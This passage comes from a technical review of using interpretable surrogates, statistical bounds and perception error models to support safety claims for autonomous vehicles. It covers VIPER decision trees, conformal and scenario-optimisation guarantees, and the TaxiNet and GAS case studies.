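V(s) is the expected total reward from that point on if the network chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the network first takes action a and then continues as usual, and "min" selects the action with the lowest Q. A large weight means that a mistake could lose a lot of reward, so the algorithm includes that situation more often in the data for the next tree. *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts the method to several agents, notes that VIPER returns the best tree from all the rounds, not necessarily the last.

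Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, where the maximum score is 21. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

They also constructed an example that shows why agreement alone is a poor target. In it, a policy that matched the expert in every situation but one earned no reward because that situation was decisive, while another policy that differed from the expert almost everywhere earned nearly the maximum.

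A simplified version of Pong shows what can go wrong with the transfer step. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. When the researchers tried to prove that it could never lose, they found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. The researchers repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but the proof does not cover the network, which might have other flaws. This was not a problem for them because they wanted the tree to replace the network.

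The Pong tree also had an easier task than a camera-based planner. The network worked from images, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. For a car, the equivalent numbers would be the positions and speeds of other road users. If these came from a simulator, the tree would describe how the planner behaves when perception makes no mistakes.

Later papers point out limits to the method. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted trees perform badly when a tree cannot approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance optimally. *MoËT* (2019) combines several trees, each covering part of the input space, which can improve performance but gives the reader more to follow.

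### Lane changes and learned planners

Many prediction networks are easier to explain than a detector because they do not work from pixels. A lane-change predictor might receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and a surrogate can use the same inputs. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* applies Shapley values directly to networks that predict how risky a situation feels. No surrogate is necessary because the networks' inputs include quantities people understand, such as distance and acceleration. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* lists similar work on driving decisions, including one study that explains a lane-change model with Shapley values and another that combines Shapley values with a random forest.

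However, a surrogate's inputs may not be readable. *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) trained a decision tree on the internal numerical codes of networks that predict how soon a car will change lanes. Such a tree might check whether the 17th number in the code is greater than 0.4. A reader can follow that check but can't tell what it means in terms of traffic.

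De Candido also found that differences between two public highway datasets reduced the accuracy of such functions by up to 70 percent. If a network behaves that differently on another highway, a surrogate fitted to data from the first highway may no longer describe the network. Developers should therefore test a surrogate on data from more than one place, even if all the data falls within the ODD.

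End-to-end planners are harder to approximate with a surrogate, as the surrogate's poor fit in the NVIDIA experiment suggests. Engineers might do better with a surrogate that predicts a narrower output, such as whether the car begins to brake within two seconds of a pedestrian stepping into the road.

The same advice applies to vision-language driving models, which process images and text and can describe their plans in words. A surrogate should imitate what the car does rather than the written description, because the description is another output of the network and may not reflect what determined the plan.

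### Size, scope and labels

A claim about the whole ODD needs a global surrogate, which covers the whole dataset, while a local surrogate explains one decision and the cases closest to it. LIME fits a simple local model around a single prediction, which suits an investigation of one missed pedestrian. Salvi and colleagues point out that this does not scale well, because someone has to select the interesting cases and fit a new model for each. Averaging many local explanations, as Ponn and colleagues did with 1,000 objects, shows which inputs matter overall but can hide a rare and dangerous combination.

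Choosing a tree's size involves a similar compromise. In Pong, raising the score from 20 to the maximum of 21 required six times as many nodes. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 96 percent of the network's reward. Software can check a tree that large, but a person cannot usefully read it. Developers can choose the size by increasing the depth until performance stops improving, as *MoËT* does to compare methods. If they want people to review the tree, they may have to stop earlier and accept more errors.

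The remaining choice is how to label the images. People can record things that software may overlook, such as a pedestrian partly hidden by an umbrella, but this is slow and annotators may disagree. Software can easily measure blur or contrast in every image, but engineers cannot tell from a split on contrast whether fog, dusk or a dirty lens was responsible. Automatic labels can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters used weather records from the nearest station, but rain can vary within a few kilometres. For a condition as important as low sun, it would make sense to calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's heading, then have a person check a sample of the images for actual glare.

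## Measuring fidelity and what it proves

Developers can easily measure how often a surrogate agrees with the network it imitates, but an agreement rate of, say, 98 percent does not by itself show how often the network will fail. Estimating the failure rate from the agreement rate also takes some probability theory and a set of test cases that resembles real driving conditions.

### From disagreement to a failure rate

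Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian. Either the decision tree predicted the miss, or the tree and the detector disagreed. Every miss falls into at least one of these groups, so their combined probability is an upper limit on the failure rate:

**P(detector misses) ≤ P(tree predicts a miss) + P(tree and detector disagree)**

P is the probability for a pedestrian picked at random from the ODD. The same reasoning applies to any component and surrogate that both give yes-or-no results.

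The limit can be well above the actual miss rate. The random forest that Ponn and colleagues fitted to the RetinaNet detector predicted misses for 31.3 percent of the objects and disagreed with RetinaNet on 17.4 percent. The inequality therefore limits RetinaNet's miss rate to at most 48.7 percent, while the actual rate in that test was 30.9 percent. The limit falls to 39.8 percent if we count only the dangerous disagreements, in which the forest predicted a detection and RetinaNet missed the object. An assessor should ask for that count separately, because the overall agreement rate does not show it.

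A surrogate can also score well without having learned anything. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a tree with no branches that always predicts a detection will agree with it 99.9 percent of the time. The inequality still holds, with 0 for the first term and 0.1 percent for the second, but every disagreement is a miss. The same is true in any region where a tree with branches predicts no misses, such as the one in the earlier claim about pedestrians less than 50 metres away, so measuring the tree's fidelity there amounts to testing the detector.

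### Why a pass-or-fail surrogate saves no samples

Suppose engineers compare the tree and the detector on n independent samples and find no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the engineers can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The borderline value is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

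The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is very close to 3. Showing a disagreement rate below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 samples, and showing one below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for a related type of bound and gives the exact minimums as 299 and 2,995. If the samples include a single disagreement, showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 4,700.

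If engineers ignore the tree, test the detector directly on n independent images and find no misses, their upper limit on the miss rate is also about 3/n. With the tree, they have to add to 3/n the rate at which the tree predicts misses, so the limit is the same at best. The surrogate therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to support a simple pass-or-fail claim.

Both methods need independent samples, so 3,000 video frames from ten drives count for far less than 3,000 separate encounters with pedestrians.

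### What a surrogate can still save

Some surrogates may reduce the amount of labelling needed. Suppose a tree predicts whether a planning network will brake. Engineers can compare their outputs on a million recorded scenes without anyone deciding whether braking was correct. Someone still has to judge whether the tree's rules are safe, but only once per branch instead of once per scene. The pedestrian tree lacks this advantage because it predicts hits and misses, which engineers can identify only if they know where the pedestrians really were.

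A surrogate also lets engineers check a whole region of inputs, whereas tests cover only individual points. A person can read every branch of a small tree, and software can analyse some larger models over a continuous range of inputs. This can reduce the first term of the inequality to exactly zero, but the disagreement term still depends on samples.

Engineers can also use a surrogate to choose tests. Suppose low sun occurs at 1 percent of crossings, but the tree predicts that most misses will happen there. Engineers could devote half their tests to low sun and then give each of those results a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, to correct for the oversampling. If the tree is wrong, they lose efficiency, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as every condition has some chance of selection. Researchers have already used this technique, called importance sampling, in vehicle testing. *Adaptive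 Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines it with control variates, which use a related quantity to reduce the random error in an estimate.

Control variates can save many samples when the goal is an average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same drives and then added simulations that had no real counterpart. If n is the number of pairs, k the number of extra simulations and ρ the correlation between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate shrinks by this factor:

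**1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)**

For the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. The benefit disappears when the correlation is weak. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulations saved essentially no real tests.

An interpretable surrogate could replace the simulator, but it would have to be accurate. The RetinaNet forest has a correlation of about 0.6 with RetinaNet's actual hits and misses, so using it would reduce the variance by at most 35 percent. Luo and colleagues also caution that their method concerns averages and may not capture rare, dangerous cases.

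### A surrogate of the safety margin

A pass-or-fail result treats a near miss and a comfortable pass as the same. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, instead use a surrogate that predicts a safety margin, in this case the smallest distance between the car and another road user during a simulated drive. Their method has five steps:

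1. Describe a traffic scenario with adjustable parameters, such as the other car's speed and the fog density.
2. Run the driving system in a simulator with many parameter settings and record the margin each time.
3. Fit a surrogate that predicts the margin from the parameters.
4. Find the largest gap between the predicted and actual margins in K random runs.
5. Use software to check that the predicted margin, minus this gap, stays above the required minimum for every parameter setting.

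If the last step succeeds, the car can violate the required margin only when the surrogate's error is larger than any error in the K runs. A result from scenario optimisation, a field that derives guarantees from random samples, limits how often that happens. With confidence of at least 1 − η, the probability is no more than the error rate ε, provided that:

**ε ≥ (2/K) × (ln(1/η) + 1)**

Li and colleagues chose an error rate of 0.01 and an η of 0.001, which means 99.9 percent confidence. With these values, the method needs 2 × (ln(1,000) + 1) / 0.01 = 1,581.6 runs, rounded up to 1,582.

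That formula is cautious. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact probability law for the largest gap, under which 688 runs are enough. But 688 random drives with no violation would support the same claim without a surrogate. The surrogate's advantage is that one set of runs yields an estimate of the margin for every parameter setting, and developers can change the required minimum without collecting new data.

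Li and colleagues tested LAV, then one of the best publicly available driving systems for the CARLA simulator, in five scenarios with two cases each. They varied eight weather conditions as well as speeds and distances, and required a margin of at least 0.1 metres. The method verified three of the ten cases:

| Scenario | Case 1: largest gap and result | Case 2: largest gap and result |
|---|---|---|
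| The car ahead brakes hard | 6.87 m, not verified | 5.42 m, verified |
| The car follows a pedestrian | 0.71 m, verified | 4.22 m, verified |
| Another car runs a red light | 4.69 m, not verified | 2.99 m, not verified |
| A cyclist (case 1) or pedestrian (case 2) crosses | 2.67 m, not verified | 2.89 m, not verified |
| Another car cuts in | 0.40 m, not verified | 0.88 m, not verified |

A failed verification does not always mean that the car is dangerous. In the first braking case, the reported counterexample had a predicted margin of 5.49 metres, which would be ample. Verification failed only because the surrogate could be wrong by 6.87 metres. In the other six failures, the surrogate itself predicted a margin below 0.1 metres for some setting, so a more accurate surrogate might not have changed the result.

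### Were the samples random and separate?

The guarantee requires the K runs to be a random sample, and the surrogate must not have been trained on them. A surrogate trained on these runs could memorise them and show a gap of zero while being badly wrong everywhere else. The "+1" in the formula stands for the one quantity engineers may fit to the sample, the size of the gap. If they also fitted the surrogate's thousands of weights to the same runs, the formula would no longer apply.

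Li and colleagues started with 900 training runs and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 1,400, which is fewer than 1,582. In each round, they chose 10 of the 50 runs because the surrogate's output was unusually high or low for them, so those 100 runs were not random.

Li and colleagues mention 3,000 runs in another context. If 1,600 of those were random and reserved for measuring the gap, the condition would hold, but they do not say so. In their procedure, training also continues until the gap is small enough. If each round measured the gap on the same runs, the final surrogate would be selected partly for doing well on them. An assessor would need a record of how each run was used.

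### The discarded runs

In two scenarios the gap was at first enormous. Li and colleagues examined the outlying runs and found that the car had sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, which left it very far from the other road user. This happened in 1 of 3,000 runs in the pedestrian-following scenario and in 26 of 3,000 in the red-light scenario. They discarded these runs as glitches and retrained the surrogates. The gap fell from 13.44 to 0.71 metres in the first scenario and from 12.03 to 2.67 metres in the second. (Their table of results lists the 2.67 under the cyclist crossing instead, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

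The discarded runs included no collisions with the other road user, because the car stopped far away, leaving a large margin. However, stopping without reason is itself a hazard, as it is with false detections of stop signs, and a safety case would have to address it separately.

Leaving out runs also weakens the guarantee, unless the developer counts them as exceptions. Calafiore's exact law covers this. If r of m runs have larger gaps than the one the developer reports, the confidence that the error rate is at most ε is:

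**1 − Σ (from i = 0 to r) of [m! / (i! (m − i)!)] × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ**

Suppose all 3,000 runs had been random and separate from training. One exception would make almost no difference. With 26 exceptions, confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent would drop from more than 99.9 percent to about 73 percent. To keep 99.9 percent confidence, the developer would have to raise the error limit to about 1.5 percent.

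### Verifiable is not the same as readable

Li and colleagues' surrogate is a neural network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. It is small enough for software to prove statements about its output over a whole range of parameters, but nobody could read it, so it is not an interpretable model by the definition used here.

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to controllers that work from images. The researchers trained small networks to imitate such a controller, using physical quantities such as position and speed as inputs instead of pixels. They then used software to calculate every state the small networks could lead to, and widened the result to allow for differences from the original controller. They tried this on three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart.

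Software can verify both small trees and trees with thousands of nodes, but people can read only the small ones. Verification checks only the properties someone specifies. It can prove that a surrogate predicts a margin above 0.1 metres without revealing that the parameters omit road gradient, or that the predicted margin grows implausibly as fog thickens. Someone who reads a small tree might notice either problem. For a claim about a numerical margin, however, a verified network with a small gap is stronger evidence than a readable tree with a large gap.

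Li and colleagues recover some readability with heat maps. They divide the range of two parameters into a 20-by-20 grid and colour each cell by how far the surrogate's prediction can fall below the required margin. In one cut-in case, the maps show that the car is safer when the other vehicle is fast and the distances are large. But the colours leave out the gap between the surrogate and the driving system, so the 99 percent guarantee does not extend to a cell that looks safe on the map.

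### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction can also bound a surrogate's error. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) apply it to a safety margin in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*. They fit the surrogate to half of the simulated runs and measure its errors on the other half, called the calibration set. The method therefore requires separate data for fitting the surrogate and measuring its error, whereas it is unclear whether Li and colleagues' study separated them.

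Suppose engineers have 78 runs. They fit the surrogate to 39 of them and calculate its error on each of the other 39. For a 95 percent guarantee, they multiply 39 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 38, and take the 38th smallest error. This is the second largest, so if the two largest errors are 1.4 and 2.6 metres, they take 1.4 metres. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within 1.4 metres of the surrogate's prediction.

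If the surrogate predicts at least 2 metres for every parameter setting in a region, the margin is above 0.6 metres with 95 percent probability, so the engineers can label the region safe. If it predicts between 1 and 3 metres, the lower limit on the margin is negative and the region remains "unknown". Fan and colleagues then split the region into smaller ones and repeat the process with new runs. For a lane-keeping system, they labelled the entire parameter space safe under one requirement, and 77 percent safe, 22 percent unsafe and less than 1 percent unknown under another.

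The 95 percent is an average in two ways, first over possible calibration sets. By Calafiore's law, about 41 percent of all sets of 39 runs would produce a limit that new runs exceed more than 5 percent of the time. More data does not solve this. In experiments by Long and colleagues on image classification, exam questions and vehicle trajectories, with 1,000 calibration samples and a 90 percent target, the standard method met its target for only about 55 percent of the calibration sets.

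Choosing a slightly larger error from the list corrects this. In the trajectory experiment, a correction based on the exact law raised the average limit only from 24.0 to 24.8 metres and met the target for about 89 percent of the sets, close to the intended 90 percent. For 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, engineers need at least 59 calibration runs, and with only 59 they must use the largest error, which matches the 3/n rule. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, explain the resemblance by showing that each method's standard guarantees can be derived from the other's.

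The second average is over situations. If low sun accounts for 4 percent of crossings, a surrogate could be wrong at every low-sun crossing and still meet a 95 percent guarantee. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a separate limit on perception error for each region of a system's states, because the errors vary by state. A developer could do the same for low sun, but would need enough independent low-sun samples.

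Engineers can also limit the errors in all four edges of a detector's box at once by adding the individual risks, as Calafiore's combination rule allows. If each of the four limits has a 1 percent error rate and 99.9 percent confidence, the combined error rate is at most 4 percent, with at least 99.6 percent confidence. The four errors do not have to be independent.

### When the road differs from the sample

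All these guarantees apply to new cases from the same source as the sample. If the road differs from those in the sample, the guarantees can fail without warning in the test results.

Situations missing from the sample weaken the limit used in the disagreement inequality. Suppose 2,995 samples without a disagreement put the disagreement rate below 0.1 percent, but 2 percent of situations on the road are of a kind the sample lacks. The surrogate and the detector might disagree in all of them, so the upper limit on the disagreement rate rises to about 2.1 percent. Direct testing can also miss failures in situations the sample lacks.

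Li and colleagues' 1 percent is a share of their random parameter settings, and they do not match those settings to real traffic. If the errors cluster in dense fog at dusk, and those conditions are ten times as common on the road as in the sample, the error rate on the road could be 10 percent. Their guarantee is also for a simulated car rather than a real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but does not remove systematic errors in the simulator.

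Long and colleagues measured how a conformal guarantee fails, using a simple predictor that assumes vehicles keep their current speed and heading. They calibrated it to 90 percent coverage on vehicles driving straight ahead, but coverage fell to 66.9 percent for turning vehicles. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors. A developer who checked only for a change of city would therefore have missed the shift from straight driving to turning, which reduced coverage.

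They restored coverage to 91.8 percent by choosing a larger error from the calibration list, as in the remedy above, and then adding an allowance of 8 metres. Together, these changes increased the limit from 20.3 to 31.1 metres, which would be of little use on a city street. Engineers also have to know in advance how large the allowance should be, and Long and colleagues describe estimating it from data as an open problem.

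Other recent bounds need similar information in different forms:

- *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) limits the loss of coverage using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of errors must move to become another. The limit can be pessimistic. If the density of the calibration errors never exceeds 0.5 per metre, a shift of just 1 centimetre on average could cost up to 10 percentage points of coverage.
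- *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) adjusts a conformal bound on a predicted safety margin for a difference between calibration and test trajectories.
- *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends a scenario bound to shifted conditions by adding a term that grows with the assumed size of the shift.
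- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration cases that are common in use. Their model consists of readable logical rules about how a system behaves over time.

Wang and colleagues' approach may suit a readable surrogate best, because developers can estimate the weights from limited data collected in use. If low sun is five times as common on the road as in the calibration set, each low-sun case counts five times. But the calibration set must contain some low-sun cases, because weighting can't make up for a missing condition.

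## Using a surrogate of perception to analyse the whole vehicle

Engineers can fit a surrogate to the detector's errors and connect it to a model of the rest of the car. They can then estimate how often the car would hit a pedestrian, not just how often the detector would miss one. These figures can differ greatly because missing a pedestrian in one frame rarely matters, but the car may kill a pedestrian if the detector keeps missing them until it is too late to brake.

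### Misses in a row

Suppose the detector has ten frames in which to find a pedestrian and misses her in each frame with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that low sun is present in 1 percent of encounters and raises the miss rate in every frame to 0.9. The chance of a complete miss becomes:

**0.99 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0035**

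That is about 1 in 290, or 35 million times higher. A test that scores single frames would barely show the change, because the average miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.8 percent.

Real detectors do miss the same object repeatedly. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this to hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which tend to stay the same from one frame to the next. *TRIM* (2026) compared two monitors that look for signs of missed objects in a lidar detector's internal activity, and the one that used a sequence of frames did better than the one that used a single frame.

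*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) makes no assumption about how misses are related. It uses the fact that the chance of missing an object in every frame cannot exceed the chance of missing it in the frame where detection is most reliable. In the paper's example, a car meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 kilometres and the miss rate in the best frame is below 1 in 1,000, so the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. This method gives a very cautious estimate. For the pedestrian above, the limit would be 10.8 percent, about 30 times the calculated risk.

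### Which errors cause a crash

Many perception errors don't change how the car drives. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts a perception error as relevant to safety only if it makes the planner brake hard unnecessarily or fail to brake hard when it should. It multiplies the rate of such errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where the error would cause a collision. Suppose perception fails to report a vehicle ahead once every 100,000 hours. If the car spends 45 percent of its time in situations where that error would cause a collision, a figure the paper quotes for highway driving, it will collide about once every 222,000 hours.

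Oboril and colleagues assume that errors and dangerous situations are independent, and the multiplication is valid only if they are. Heavy spray could violate that assumption by both hiding the vehicles ahead and making them brake.

The timing of interruptions in braking also matters. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) analyses a car braking from 54 km/h for a stopped vehicle. In one case, braking is interrupted twice, for a total of 4 seconds, and the car hits the vehicle at about 22 km/h. A single interruption of 2.4 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. If the interruptions total less than 1.97 seconds, the car stops in time regardless of when they occur.

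Other software in the car can also make up for misses. A tracker keeps a record of recently detected objects. In a similar scenario from Salvi and colleagues, the tracker loses a stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their analysis on a complete driving system in a simulator. They deleted the stopped vehicle from the detector's output for a number of consecutive frames, timed to do the most harm, and ran each test 100 times. With 23 missing frames there were no collisions, though by the 3/n rule the true collision rate could still be up to about 3 percent. The car crashed in 17 percent of runs with 24 missing frames and in every run with 27. Their simplified model had predicted that up to 16 missing frames would be safe. This prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate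 as hard as possible whenever the detector missed the obstacle.

### Replacing the camera and the network

To calculate the risk for the whole vehicle, engineers can replace the camera and the network with a perception error model. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines it as:

**PEM(W) = W + ε**

W is the true state of the surroundings, and ε is the error that sensing and perception add to it. The model only needs to predict how wrong the network's estimate is likely to be, not how the network produces that estimate from pixels.

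One common surrogate is a table of error rates. Engineers divide the possible situations into a limited number of states, run the network on labelled images from each state and count how often it gives each answer. They then add rules for how the controller responds to each answer and how the vehicle moves. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. Software called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

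The alternative is to bound the error. If the network's estimate of a pedestrian's distance is never wrong by more than 3 metres, engineers can try to prove that the car stops in time for every error within that limit. A single bound is easy to understand, but someone has to show that the network's errors stay within it.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues took this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues write in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) that the guarantee that such an abstraction covers the network is only probabilistic, and that it does not translate into a probability that the whole system is safe. One difficulty is that a bound that holds for 99 percent of images may still fail on several in a row.

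### TaxiNet: an aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the table method on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates how far the plane is from the line and which way it is pointing. The researchers sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings, then compared them with the correct answers for 11,108 images. For the heading, they found:

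| Actual heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A person can read this surrogate and see at once that the network is much better at recognising a plane pointing left than one pointing right. The researchers think the camera's position may explain the difference.

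A reader can also use the published model to trace an error to its consequence. Suppose the plane is on the centre line but pointing right. The network outputs the correct position 84.2 percent of the time and misclassifies the heading as left 10.7 percent of the time. The model treats these as independent, so they occur together about 9 percent of the time. In that case, the controller steers further right and the plane exceeds the permitted angle of 35 degrees. Because the model has only three headings, one wrong turn counts as a failure, so the calculated risk partly reflects how coarse the model is.

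The zero in the table is also uncertain. The network never reported "right" in the 2,101 images where the plane pointed left, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.14 percent. The confidence intervals that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated to allow for the limited number of images leave out errors that never occurred in the data.

They also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1 percent of the images, and accuracy on the heading rose from 70 to 76 percent. If the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and after a set number of rejections it stops the manoeuvre. The researchers found that it would very rarely have to stop. With ten attempts, the chance of ten rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But this again assumes that the rejections are independent, and if fog caused the first,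 it would probably cause the next nine.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dealt with part of this problem by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network identified the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They made a separate table for each group and calculated the highest probability of straying too far from the centre line over 40 steps, for a plane that almost always starts in the correct position:

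| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table in the last row treats the light as if it could change at random at every step. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A decision tree with a branch for low sun could provide the same kind of split for a pedestrian detector, if the developer has enough images with and without low sun.

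Watson and colleagues also give a bound for journeys whose order of conditions is unknown. If the probability of failure in each segment is at most ε, the probability of failure over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For 20 segments with a risk of 1 percent each, the bound is about 18 percent. It holds only if the vehicle ends each segment in a state that is an acceptable start for the next.

DeepDECS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses a model of the network's errors to design the controller. Software searches for a controller that meets the safety requirements despite those errors, rather than calculating the risk of an existing one. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that the system can generate a new controller after a network update. The error model can be as readable as the TaxiNet tables.

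### GAS: a surrogate for the complete vehicle

*GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) aims to make simulation faster. It studies a farm vehicle driving between crop rows, a car on a straight road, a car on a curve and two versions of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The farm-vehicle study used 121 combinations of position and heading, with 350 simulated images of each showing different crops and lighting. It recorded the average and spread of the network's estimates for each combination and fitted a polynomial that predicts both for any position and heading. A second polynomial then replaced the entire vehicle, including its perception, steering and motion.

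They compared this surrogate with the original simulation over 100 time steps. For at least 97 of the steps in each of the five scenarios, the two showed no statistically significant difference in the probability of remaining safe. For the farm vehicle, the work took 8.5 hours instead of 19.5, and nearly all of that time was spent producing and processing images. The method was 3.7 times faster on average across the five scenarios. If developers change only the steering software, they can reuse the perception model and repeat the analysis within seconds.

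The surrogate draws a new random perception error every tenth of a second, so errors to the left and right partly cancel out. But a skid mark that hides the lane line for several seconds could push the car steadily to one side. The surrogate's agreement with the original simulation eases this concern only if that simulation kept such conditions constant during a drive.

GAS does not produce a whole-vehicle model that engineers can check by reading it. The farm vehicle's final polynomial has 70 terms, 53 of which combine several variables. Engineers can still plot the predicted perception errors. Adee and colleagues' lidar maps are easier to interpret. They show the miss rate in each area around the car, which in their data was slightly higher in front and on the right.

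### Recent work on driving

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply error models to road traffic. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates how much the probability of an accident depends on the braking state when perception fails. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts six types of false perception between the perception and control software in a simulator, then measures collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle. This tests how the car responds to an error without needing an image that causes the error.

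*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work on automatic emergency braking that reached a similar conclusion. According to that work, photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the error model reproduces the main characteristics and probabilities of the errors. Omitting it would save a great deal of computing, but timing has to be among those characteristics. A manufacturer using such a model to support a European approval would also have to meet the credibility rules for simulation.

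*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perceived state while a simulated vehicle is driving. The correction rarely caused unnecessary steering, but in some scenarios the vehicle still could not finish safely.

### Does the error model have the same blind spots?

Engineers build an error model from the same kind of test data they use to score the detector, so a hazard missing from the images is also missing from the calculated collision risk, however carefully they model the brakes. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that their images represent the plane's operating conditions, and Joshi and colleagues warn that GAS depends on the same assumption.

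One response is to use the vehicle model to guide the search for new data. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) starts with a simple surrogate of perception and searches for simulated drives that end in a safety violation. It uses those drives to improve the surrogate, designs a controller that tolerates the perception errors, and repeats the process. In simulated lane keeping and automatic braking, this produced safe controllers and a simpler model of the network. But the search can only find conditions that the simulator can produce.

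A better approach is to start with the collision and work out which errors would cause it, without using any images. In the stopped-vehicle test, for example, the car needed 56 frames to stop, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive a requirement to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within any 56 consecutive frames. The requirement depends on the brakes, the tracker and the car's speed, and it stays the same even if the detector has an unknown weakness. It also gives testers a more useful measure than an average miss rate.

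Developers must still show, using representative data, that the detector meets the requirement. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing the ODD into conditions such as weather and vehicle type and estimating the rate of dangerous sequences in each. They argue that developers do not need to prove which condition causes the misses, although ISO 21448 calls for identifying triggering conditions. The cause may matter little if the rate is acceptable in every part of the ODD, but an unrecognised cause can become more common after launch, and the measured rates would then be out of date.

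The backward method also needs an interface that people can understand, such as a list of detected objects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that it does not work for systems made up mainly of neural networks that exchange learned codes, because nobody can specify which sequences of those codes would be dangerous.

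## How surrogates mislead and how to find out

A surrogate can match a network on nearly every test image and still give a false explanation of how it works. Most experiments that show this come from lending and criminal justice, where auditors ask whether a model treats people differently because of their race or sex. An auditor could similarly ask whether a pedestrian detector misses more people in low sun than in other light. But none of these experiments involved a driving system, so they show how a surrogate could mislead in a car's safety case, but not how often it would.

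### Errors concentrated in one condition

The earlier decision tree agrees with the detector on 98 percent of 20,000 images, which leaves 400 disagreements. Suppose 300 of these occur among the 500 images that show pedestrians in deep shade. The tree's fidelity is then only 40 percent on those images and 99.5 percent on the rest. A safety case that reports only the average would omit this difference.

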